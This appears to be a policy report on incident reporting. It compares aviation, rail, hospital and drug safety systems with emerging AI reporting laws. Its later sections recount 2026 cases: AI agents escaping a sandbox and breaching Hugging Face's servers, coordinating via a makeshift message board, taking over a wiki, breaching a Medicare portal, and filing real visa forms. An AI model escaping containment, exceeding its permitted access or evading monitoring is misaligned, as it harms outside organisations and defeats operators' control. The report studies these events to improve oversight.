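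The analysts also combine reports about the same event and select some for closer study. They may phone the pilot to ask what she saw or how she understood her instructions. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip to her as proof that she reported, removes the names of people and companies from the record, and destroys the original. Fewer than 20% of reports become finished records in a public database, and NASA keeps only a broad classification of the rest.

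Destroying the original report makes the promise of confidentiality easier to believe, because NASA no longer has a name to give to an inspector or a court. But it also prevents anyone from asking the pilot a new question a year later. Drug regulators, by contrast, keep the reporter's contact details.

### What the immunity covers

ASRS reporters get two kinds of protection, which Reynard calls use immunity and transactional immunity. Use immunity stops the FAA from using the report as evidence. Transactional immunity can spare the pilot a penalty even if the FAA learns of her mistake another way, for instance from radar. The FAA may still record that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

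1. She broke the rule by accident.
2. The event involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unqualified.
3. The FAA has not found her in violation of any aviation rule in the previous five years.
4. She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

Reynard considers use immunity essential but thinks a reporting system might succeed without the waiver of penalties. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979 after a dispute, and Reynard believes that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting programme.

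### Two million reports and no accident rate

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received 2,068,784 reports in total. These figures indicate how willing people are to report, but they don't measure whether flying has become safer.

Airlines record flight hours, so aviation has good exposure data. But as with drug reactions, nobody knows what share of events people report, so dividing the reports by flight hours would not give a reliable rate of events. The count also depends on how much people fly. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, NASA received 65,656 reports, 39% fewer than in 2019.

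The FAA also warns that, apart from alerts, nobody investigates the reports to verify them. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. Some people report mainly to reduce their own blame. The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS to measure trends and recommends it for finding hazards that deserve further study. For example, one report of a misleading chart is enough reason to check the chart.

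### A railway copy that few railways joined

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) modelled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) on ASRS. The FRA started a pilot in 2007 and began full operation in 2014. A train driver who misses a temporary speed limit usually has three working days to report it to NASA, which removes identifying details and waits at least 30 days before sending the report to a review team at the railway. The team, typically managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector, looks for the cause and suggests a remedy, and the railway decides whether to adopt it.

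By August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 US railways had joined the close call system, though they employed about 23% of eligible workers, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit for Congress. None of the seven largest freight railways took part, and two of them had left after the pilot.

GAO interviewed 14 railways outside the scheme. Ten, including all seven of the largest, said they already had similar internal systems. Six had concerns about the protection from discipline, and three of those feared that workers would report just to escape punishment. Five complained that reports arrived too late to be useful, and five doubted that reports would stay confidential. One small railway had so few staff and incidents that colleagues could easily guess who had filed a report.

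Some of the railways that did join received little useful information. One had received a single report since 2019. Another review team received a report containing only the words "I was speeding", which gave the team nothing to fix. NASA needed to phone the reporter in 73% of cases and reached them in 60% of those.

Under political pressure, all the largest freight railways promised to join after a freight train derailed and released toxic gases in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Kelley (2025) reported that none had fully joined by August 2025, though two had started partial trials. By then, the FRA had closed the working group that was negotiating the terms. A bill introduced in 2026 would require the largest freight railways and Amtrak to take part for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*.

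Rail probably differs from aviation most in who can punish the reporter. A pilot who strays from her altitude fears losing her licence, and the FAA could promise leniency to every pilot in the country at once. A train driver who speeds also fears that his employer will suspend or dismiss him. The FRA cannot waive a railway's discipline, so each railway has to sign an agreement, and a company that relies on discipline has little reason to sign.

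Airlines can discipline pilots too, yet many have agreed to limits on discipline under the Aviation Safety Action Program, which is separate from ASRS and covers reports within individual companies. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of these programmes at 262 operators, and most include a third party such as a union. Years of experience with ASRS may have made it easier for airlines to accept these limits, and the railways had no such history.

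A pilot can file as many ASRS reports as she likes, and loses the waiver only if the FAA has found her in violation within the previous five years. The railways argued that they wanted only what aviation already had, but their trade association described a different rule. It said that airline workers could face discipline if they reported the same violation twice in five years, according to Fortune's *railroad giants slam the brakes on safety hotline* (2023). Under the railways' version, reporting a mistake could itself expose a worker to discipline the next time.

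C3RS also communicated its lessons poorly. NASA has published a monthly newsletter of lessons from ASRS since 1979, but GAO found that most C3RS newsletters were not on either agency's website, so railways outside the scheme had little way to see the benefits of joining. Even within a railway, lessons did not always spread. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals of one large freight railway. One terminal's team replaced some outdated terminology that it thought other terminals probably used too, but did not recommend the change elsewhere. Staff also distrusted the scheme, perhaps because it was due to last only a year and the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after about that long.

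C3RS may still have helped the railways that joined. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* cites an FRA analysis in which accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railways and 3% at others. But joining was voluntary, and the participants included many passenger lines and none of the largest freight railways, so some of the difference may come from the kind of railway that volunteers.

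### Hospitals show why more reports can be good news

Hospital staff usually report to their own employer, so their reports are more like calls to a railway's internal hotline than reports to ASRS. England's National Reporting and Learning System combined such reports from across the health service until Learn from Patient Safety Events replaced it. A national collection can show that nurses in twenty hospitals have confused the same two vials, when staff at each hospital might see only an isolated mistake.

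American hospitals mostly run their own reporting systems, but the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 encourages them to share reports with outside patient safety organisations. The law generally keeps material prepared for this purpose out of malpractice suits. This protection does not cover medical records, so an injured patient can still use them to show what happened.

It is tempting to rank hospitals by how many incidents they report, but this can put the safer hospital last. Suppose that staff at Hospital A make 300 medication errors in a year and report 20% of them, while staff at Hospital B make 200 and report 60%:

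| | Errors | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Hospital B | 200 | 60% | 120 |

Hospital B files twice as many reports despite making a third fewer errors. If a regulator punished it for filing more reports, its staff would learn to report less. But a high number of reports can also indicate real danger, so the regulator needs evidence that does not depend on staff reports.

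Patients' records are one source for estimating how much harm goes unreported. Reviewers take a random sample of records, look for signs of harm, and check how many of those harms appear in the hospital's incident system. If they find 50 harms and staff had reported 10 of them, the capture rate is 20%. The inspector general of the US health department published studies of this kind in 2012 and 2025, and both found that hospitals had missed much of the harm. One reason was that staff often did not think an event needed reporting. Confidentiality does little to change that, but clearer definitions and training might.

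If reports of harmless errors rise while serious injuries in the medical records stay level or fall, staff are probably becoming more willing to report errors. If both rise, the hospital may have a growing safety problem. Researchers have also directly studied whether reporting itself makes hospitals safer.

### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's tests, in which an AI model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

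A pilot would probably see this as a near miss, because something went wrong but caused little damage. But US agencies classify such events by whether an AI agent compromised the limits set by its operator. In October 2026 the standards agency NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent compromises those limits by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near miss" creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but stops short of one. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident. If a safeguard had stopped the model before it reached the live website, the event might have been a control near miss.

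Other developers published accounts too. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. As with Hospitals A and B, a higher count doesn't mean that OpenAI is more dangerous than a company that published fewer cases. It also doesn't prove that OpenAI is more open, because outsiders don't know how many cases each company found or how hard it looked.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that companies also decide for themselves when to disclose and whom to tell. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised for the delay. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

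Developers are sometimes slow to discover an incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. A pilot generally knows when she has nearly hit another aircraft, but an engineer may not know what one of thousands of agents did overnight. People can't report events they never noticed, even when promised confidentiality, so near-miss reporting for AI depends on good logs and on someone checking them.

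All these disclosures came from companies. ASRS takes reports from individuals, and AI has no close equivalent. Staff can use whistleblower channels, but those are typically for accusing an employer of breaking a rule or concealing a danger, and NASA (2017) states that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, protects some employees who make such accusations and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who accidentally gave an agent a live password, and revoked it before the agent used it, would be reporting her own mistake rather than her employer's misconduct, and she needs a way to do that without losing her job.

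Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about flaws in models, attacks on them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice.

### Would a safe harbour work for AI?

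A safe harbour is a rule that protects people or companies from some legal consequences if they meet set conditions, as the ASRS waiver does for pilots. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends trial schemes to encourage early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Hoefer explains that such protection is needed because a candid report may list what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same details.

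The four ASRS conditions are a starting point, but they were written for individual pilots and would have to change for a company that runs millions of AI sessions.

| Condition for a pilot | Possible condition for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| She broke the rule by accident | The developer neither intended the model's action nor ignored earlier warnings about it |
| No crime or accident | The event harmed nobody outside the company |
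| No violation found in five years | The developer has not left the same fault uncorrected after an earlier report |
| Report within ten days of when she knew or should have known | The same, so that poor monitoring does not extend the deadline |

The third condition needs the biggest change. A pilot can reasonably expect to go five years without a violation, but a large developer probably can't, and would soon lose its protection permanently. The fourth would be hard to apply in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic notified the police soon after it detected the tip, but a regulator would have to decide whether the company should have detected the tip in July.

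GovAI would also make near-miss reporting compulsory, which seems to conflict with aviation's experience. Reynard warns that compulsory systems may collect more reports but that people tend to fill them in superficially. However, a voluntary system with only a few companies could lose most of its information if one or two of them stayed out, as C3RS did when the large freight railways did not join. A government could require companies to report the basic facts of a near miss and separately invite their engineers to explain in confidence how it happened. This would fit Wei and Heim's finding that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs.

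Confidentiality is difficult because there are so few AI companies. NASA can hide one pilot among tens of thousands, but readers could probably guess which developer's model had filed visa forms. Small railways face the same difficulty, and some now share a review team run by the non-profit Short Line Safety Institute. An AI scheme could also use a shared team and publish only the type of failure, such as "the agent replaced a broken test site with a live one". The scheme could conceal the reporting engineer's identity more easily than the company's, and the engineer needs that protection more, though colleagues in a team of six might still recognise her story.

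Competition gives developers another reason to withhold details, since a report on a failure may reveal how a company trains or deploys its models. Airlines also compete, but one airline's crash can make passengers nervous about flying with any of them, so they share an interest in preventing crashes. AI developers may have a similar interest if one company's accident would bring restrictions on all of them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to influence the biggest developers, and someone would have to judge whether a company that reported nothing had nothing to report.

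AI companies mostly lack unions, which help run confidential reporting schemes at airlines and railways. Unions told the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) that workers would trust its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) less without union involvement. The agency replied in *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) that some railways already ran C3RS for staff without union representation. Its new rule therefore allows agreements without a union's signature, though the FRA intends to require employees on the review team in most cases. AI companies could likewise let staff elect representatives. But an AI engineer, like a train driver, has reason to fear her employer, and a government waiver would not stop the company from dismissing her for reporting an error. She would need separate legal protection or a binding promise from the company.

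The last objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Developers have the staff and money to shape the terms of a safe harbour, and an agency that depends on their goodwill for reports may hesitate to act against them. ASRS reduces this risk by having NASA, which has no power to punish, collect the reports, while the FAA can still investigate using radar, inspectors and complaints. NIST could take NASA's role for AI, since it does not regulate developers, but nobody can yet independently observe what happens inside AI companies the way the FAA can in aviation. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and the developers themselves.

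A broad safe harbour would therefore be riskier for AI than for aviation, because the protected report might be the only evidence. One way to limit the damage, based on the American hospital law, is to protect the company's analysis of what went wrong but leave the original logs open to investigators and courts. The Philadelphia police could then obtain the logs of what the model sent them, even if they could not use the engineers' candid discussion of why it did so.

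## Compulsory notices of serious events

Drug companies, airlines and banks must report certain serious events to a regulator within a fixed time, whereas NASA's confidential scheme depends on people's willingness to report. For compulsory notices, lawmakers must decide in advance which events count. That is harder for general-purpose AI than for a bank's payment system, because there is no standard list of the ways a model can fail. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California has since joined them, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027.

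### The parts of a duty to notify

Suppose a patient in Ohio dies of liver failure while taking a new antidepressant, and her doctor tells the manufacturer on 1 March. US rules require manufacturers to report reactions that are both serious and unexpected. A reaction is serious if, for example, it kills someone, puts them in hospital or causes a birth defect, and unexpected if the label doesn't mention it. If the label doesn't mention liver failure, the manufacturer must report the death to the FDA within 15 calendar days of receiving the information, which means by 16 March. The doctor may also report it but doesn't have to. If a post-mortem then shows that the patient had hepatitis, the manufacturer must send a follow-up report within another 15 days. If it fails to report, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval.

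The manufacturer doesn't have to show that the drug caused the death, which could take far longer than 15 days. EU rules also allow 15 days for serious reactions, but they include reactions already listed on the label. For milder reactions that occur in the EU, they allow 90 days.

EU aviation law covers near misses too. Regulation 376/2014 applies to events that endangered an aircraft or could have, and a companion regulation lists them, including bird strikes and any rejected take-off. A captain who rejects a take-off has 72 hours to report it, normally to the airline, which then has 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority. If the airline's analysis finds a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months.

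The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has set much shorter deadlines for banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Suppose a bank notices at 9 a.m. that its payment app has stopped working. The bank must report the failure if it affects a critical service and crosses certain thresholds. For example, a failure that causes two hours of downtime and affects more than 10% of the service's customers would be enough. If staff classify the incident as major at 3 p.m., the first notice is due by 7 p.m. The bank must then send an update within 72 hours of that notice and a final report within a month of the update.

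| | Drug reactions (US) | Aviation occurrences (EU) | Major technology incidents in finance (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious and not on the label | A listed event that endangered an aircraft or people, or could have | A critical service affected, plus numerical thresholds or a malicious intrusion |
| Duty-holder | Manufacturer | Crew and other staff, then their organisation | Financial firm |
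| First deadline | 15 days after receiving the information | 72 hours for staff, 72 hours for the organisation | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of noticing |
| Recipient | FDA | National aviation authority | Financial supervisor |
| Follow-up | New information within 15 days | Preliminary analysis within 30 days, final normally within three months | Update within 72 hours, final report a month later |
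| Penalty | Can include loss of approval | Set by each country | Set mainly by each country |

The deadlines partly reflect what the recipient can do with an early warning. A supervisor who hears about a failing payment system may be able to protect other banks the same day, while a drug regulator usually needs several similar cases before changing a label. Because the first notice under DORA is due within four hours, it will contain little more than the fact of the failure, and the explanation has to come in the later reports.

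### What the EU requires of AI developers

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Developers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the article's deadline as "without undue delay", which doesn't specify a number of days.

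An incident is "serious" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

1. A person dies or suffers serious harm to health.
2. Critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption.
3. Someone infringes obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.
4. Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. It is unclear, for instance, how much harm to property counts as "serious". A drug company deciding whether a reaction is serious, by contrast, can check whether the patient went to hospital.

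The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily, sets the missing reporting deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

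The Code sets a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't among the four results listed in the Act. The Commission also counts them as serious incidents in its guidelines, but Fischer and Presta note that these aren't binding.

Article 73 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must notify national authorities within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days of a death and 15 days of most other serious incidents. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Commission's draft form for serious incidents as extensive and advises companies to keep their documentation up to date, since the deadlines leave little time to prepare it. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, so Article 73 will have little practical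 effect before then. Once both articles apply, one failure could require two notices, for example one from the company that sells a recruitment tool and another from the developer of the model inside it.

The AI Office has been able to punish developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

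### What US law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues set out:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
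4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This law defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the EU's 3% of turnover.

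New York's RAISE Act originally tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The amended law adopts California's definition. It and Illinois's SB 315 both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours and take effect at the start of 2027.

Federal law imposes no general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the federal and state rules that could apply to particular cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of some leaks of personal data. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it if no data leaked and no investors or consumers were harmed. One bill in Congress would require companies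 to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, and a Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence of precautions. The October 2026 federal guidance on "control incidents" remains voluntary.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | First deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | In force, with fines available since August |
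| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | In force |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | In force from the start of 2027 |

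These duties fall mainly on developers, who can't always see what happens to their models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, it could run on its victims' own machines, and the developer might learn of it from the news. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore recommends extending incident reporting across the whole supply chain.

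### The Hugging Face breach

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, describes a test OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers.

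Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause five days later. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, an outside evaluator, then published an investigation. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of OpenAI's findings, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks this as the most severe activity of its kind by the company's models so far and attributes it mainly to the unreleased model.

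Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI. Arnold and Llerena explain why. The first three kinds of critical safety incident all require actual harm, and the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind, deception, has several conditions. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have been using every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide anything. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to satisfy is that the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

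Because all the conditions must hold at once, a developer can find each one plausible and still conclude that it does not have to report. If three conditions were independent and each had a 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be about 22% (0.6³). Arnold and Llerena also object that the developer may need a full investigation to know whether a model deceived anyone or whether the risk rose, even though a report is meant to start such an investigation. The American drug rule avoids this problem because reporting depends only on how serious the reaction was and whether the label listed it.

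OpenAI notified the EU, most likely because the Code of Practice, which it signed in 2025, sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act itself required a notice. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the breach. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) think it does, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

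One reason for that warning may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and attacks real systems. If all the agents had run on the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a better argument for staying silent. Developers often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so similar cases seem likely. Arnold and Llerena expect most incidents to go unreported under existing laws and governments to keep being surprised.

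The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their agents' break-ins were insufficient, and sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, though officially it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter said the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would test how much the exemption covers.

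### One company, two different decisions

Two other incidents show how much discretion the EU's unclear threshold leaves to developers. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that in May 2026 thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, even though nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and property damage seems to have been slight. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company.

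Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests two reasons a developer might report an event below the threshold. OpenAI had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. The Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes reporting less risky. A developer under less public pressure at the time could read the same definition and report nothing.

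Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed when the report about the wiki arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the company reported "without undue delay". The agents were active on the wiki in the spring, and Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about them for weeks before saying anything publicly. If the AI Office published only the dates on which a developer learned of an incident and reported it, outsiders could at least check whether the developer had met the deadline.

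### A late notice to Australia

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows how late a report can come without a firm deadline. An OpenAI agent got into the portal in June 2026, but the government didn't hear about it until September, Information Age reported in November. OpenAI waited about a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, so the breach had probably gone unnoticed for a month or more before that. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began planning tighter rules for AI.

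A month is longer than any numerical deadline for a first notice in the two tables. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Staged reporting exists to prevent this kind of delay. Under a rule like DORA's, OpenAI could have sent a short notice on the first day saying that an agent had entered the portal, and then a month later explained how it happened.

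A deadline would not have shortened the earlier period, when nobody at OpenAI knew. Most of the deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of an event, so a developer that checks its logs once a quarter can report an event months after it happened without breaking the rule. Lawmakers could instead count from when the company should have known, as the FAA does for pilots who want its waiver, but then they would also have to specify how closely a developer must monitor its agents.

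OpenAI also sent its email to a general public inbox, which a named recipient would have prevented. But most AI laws name a regulator as the recipient, and a notice to California's emergency office would not have reached the people running a portal in Canberra. A duty to notify should therefore include the organisation the agent broke into, which can change its passwords the same day. Governments could also pass notices to each other. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU if they sign a confidentiality agreement.

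### Actual harm or near misses?

A threshold based on actual harm has two advantages. A death is easier to recognise than a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and few events qualify, so the regulator can look closely at each one. But if a law requires reports only after mass injury or enormous damage, the government will learn little from them that it would not learn from the news. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout of an AI agent so far has clearly met the American state definition.

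A near-miss rule could have caught precursors to the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that models were getting out of the sandbox and onto the open internet. On 27 June, according to Constantin, a monitoring tool flagged agents that were using a makeshift message board to help them move through the network, but the staff on duty saw no need to stop the test. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company failed to act on several such signs. A five-day deadline for near misses would have required a notice about the first escape by early June, about six weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

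The notice might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's own staff had the alert and let the test run, and a regulator reading a short summary would probably have understood less than they did. The duty to notify might have done more good inside the company, because a manager who has to sign a notice saying that models escaped from a sandbox may find it harder to leave the sandbox running unchanged.

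Near misses can be so numerous that nobody reads the notices. If ten developers each ran a million agent sessions a day, and the agent did something its operator did not allow in one session in 100,000, the developers would send a total of 100 notices a day. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If they all worked only on these notices, each would receive almost three new cases a day. The FDA copes with millions of reports because they use standard terms that analysts can search by computer, but AI notices have no such terms yet.

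Broad reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a developer must report whatever its risk assessments reveal, but no rule sets how thorough they must be, it can avoid reporting by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for the assessments and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file.

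Voluntary reporting has a similar problem, because companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face breach and may now face a formal investigation and a fine. An investigation may well be justified, but another developer could conclude that it should not report borderline cases. A duty that clearly covered such cases would remove the advantage of staying quiet, at least for companies that expect the regulator to find out.

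The amount of detail required can depend on how serious the event is. Arnold and Llerena argue that a broad trigger is reasonable when the report is short, and that lawmakers should save narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures. A developer could send a few standard fields about a near miss, perhaps in a monthly batch, and a full account only of a break-in at another organisation or an event the regulator asks about. The Code of Practice already partly follows this approach. Hennis notes that near misses can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework, even though the signatory doesn't have to report each one to the AI Office as an incident.

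Reporting duties should treat internal use the same as public use. GovAI recommends that they cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The damage to Hugging Face's servers was the same whether or not customers could buy the model. California's definition already covers any frontier model, released or not, so its weakness is the harm threshold. The EU's definition also has a harm threshold, and the research exemption adds a second gap.

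### Triggers for a product with no standard list of failures

Aviation authorities can list reportable events because aircraft have failed in similar ways for decades, and a crew knows when it has abandoned a take-off. Financial supervisors can set numerical thresholds because banks count their customers and their minutes of downtime. In *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) propose requiring a report when AI-driven trades move a price by more than 5%, or push trading volume more than 20% above or below its 30-day average. They tested their database on synthetic incidents, so it isn't known whether these thresholds would identify the right events. But a regulator could at least apply them, whereas there is no comparable number for a chatbot that gives medical advice in one conversation and writes code in the next.

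The drug rule may suit AI better, because no one has a complete list of side effects either. Regulators defined the levels of severity but not the kinds of reaction, and they treat a reaction as unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. AI developers publish safety reports with many new models, describing how the model behaved in tests and which safeguards should contain it. A law could treat these reports like drug labels and require a notice when a model does something dangerous that its report did not describe, or gets past a safeguard that the report relied on. This would fit Arnold and Llerena's view that unexpected information is among the most useful to report.

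However, the FDA approves the wording of a drug label, while AI developers write their own safety reports. A company could describe every kind of misbehaviour in vague terms and claim that nothing was unexpected. Unreleased models may also have no published report to compare incidents with.

A short list of fixed triggers would help with both problems if it named events that engineers can observe. Examples include an agent reaching a network that its operator had closed to it, entering another organisation's computers without permission, switching off its own monitoring, or copying model weights to an outside server. Engineers could establish any of these without judging whether the model meant to deceive. The first trigger would have applied to OpenAI's sandbox in late May. The list would need regular revision, so lawmakers would have to let a regulator add events and drop those that have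 become routine, as Arnold and Llerena recommend.

Fixed triggers therefore suit AI agents that cross a boundary, because each crossing has a definite time and usually leaves a record. They work much less well for gradual or scattered harm. When a model marks down job applicants with certain names, the developer has no definite date from which to count a 15-day deadline, and the model may have been doing it for a year before anyone notices.

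## Independent investigations of single events

A regulator notified of a serious event usually knows what happened but not why, so someone has to investigate. Aviation has the most developed rules for these investigations. Hospitals mostly investigate themselves. In August 2026, METR published an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but it had to work on terms agreed with OpenAI.

### How an air accident investigation runs

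Countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, summarises the procedure. If a French-built airliner flown by a Turkish airline crashes in Kenya, Kenya leads the investigation, and France and Turkey may each send a representative with advisers. Kenya's investigators must be independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. Kenya must protect the wreckage for as long as the investigators need it.

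After an accident that attracts heightened public attention, the investigators should publish the established facts within 30 days. They later send a draft of the final report to the other countries for comment, and should append any comments they reject. The final report is due within 12 months if possible. If it takes longer, the investigators must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

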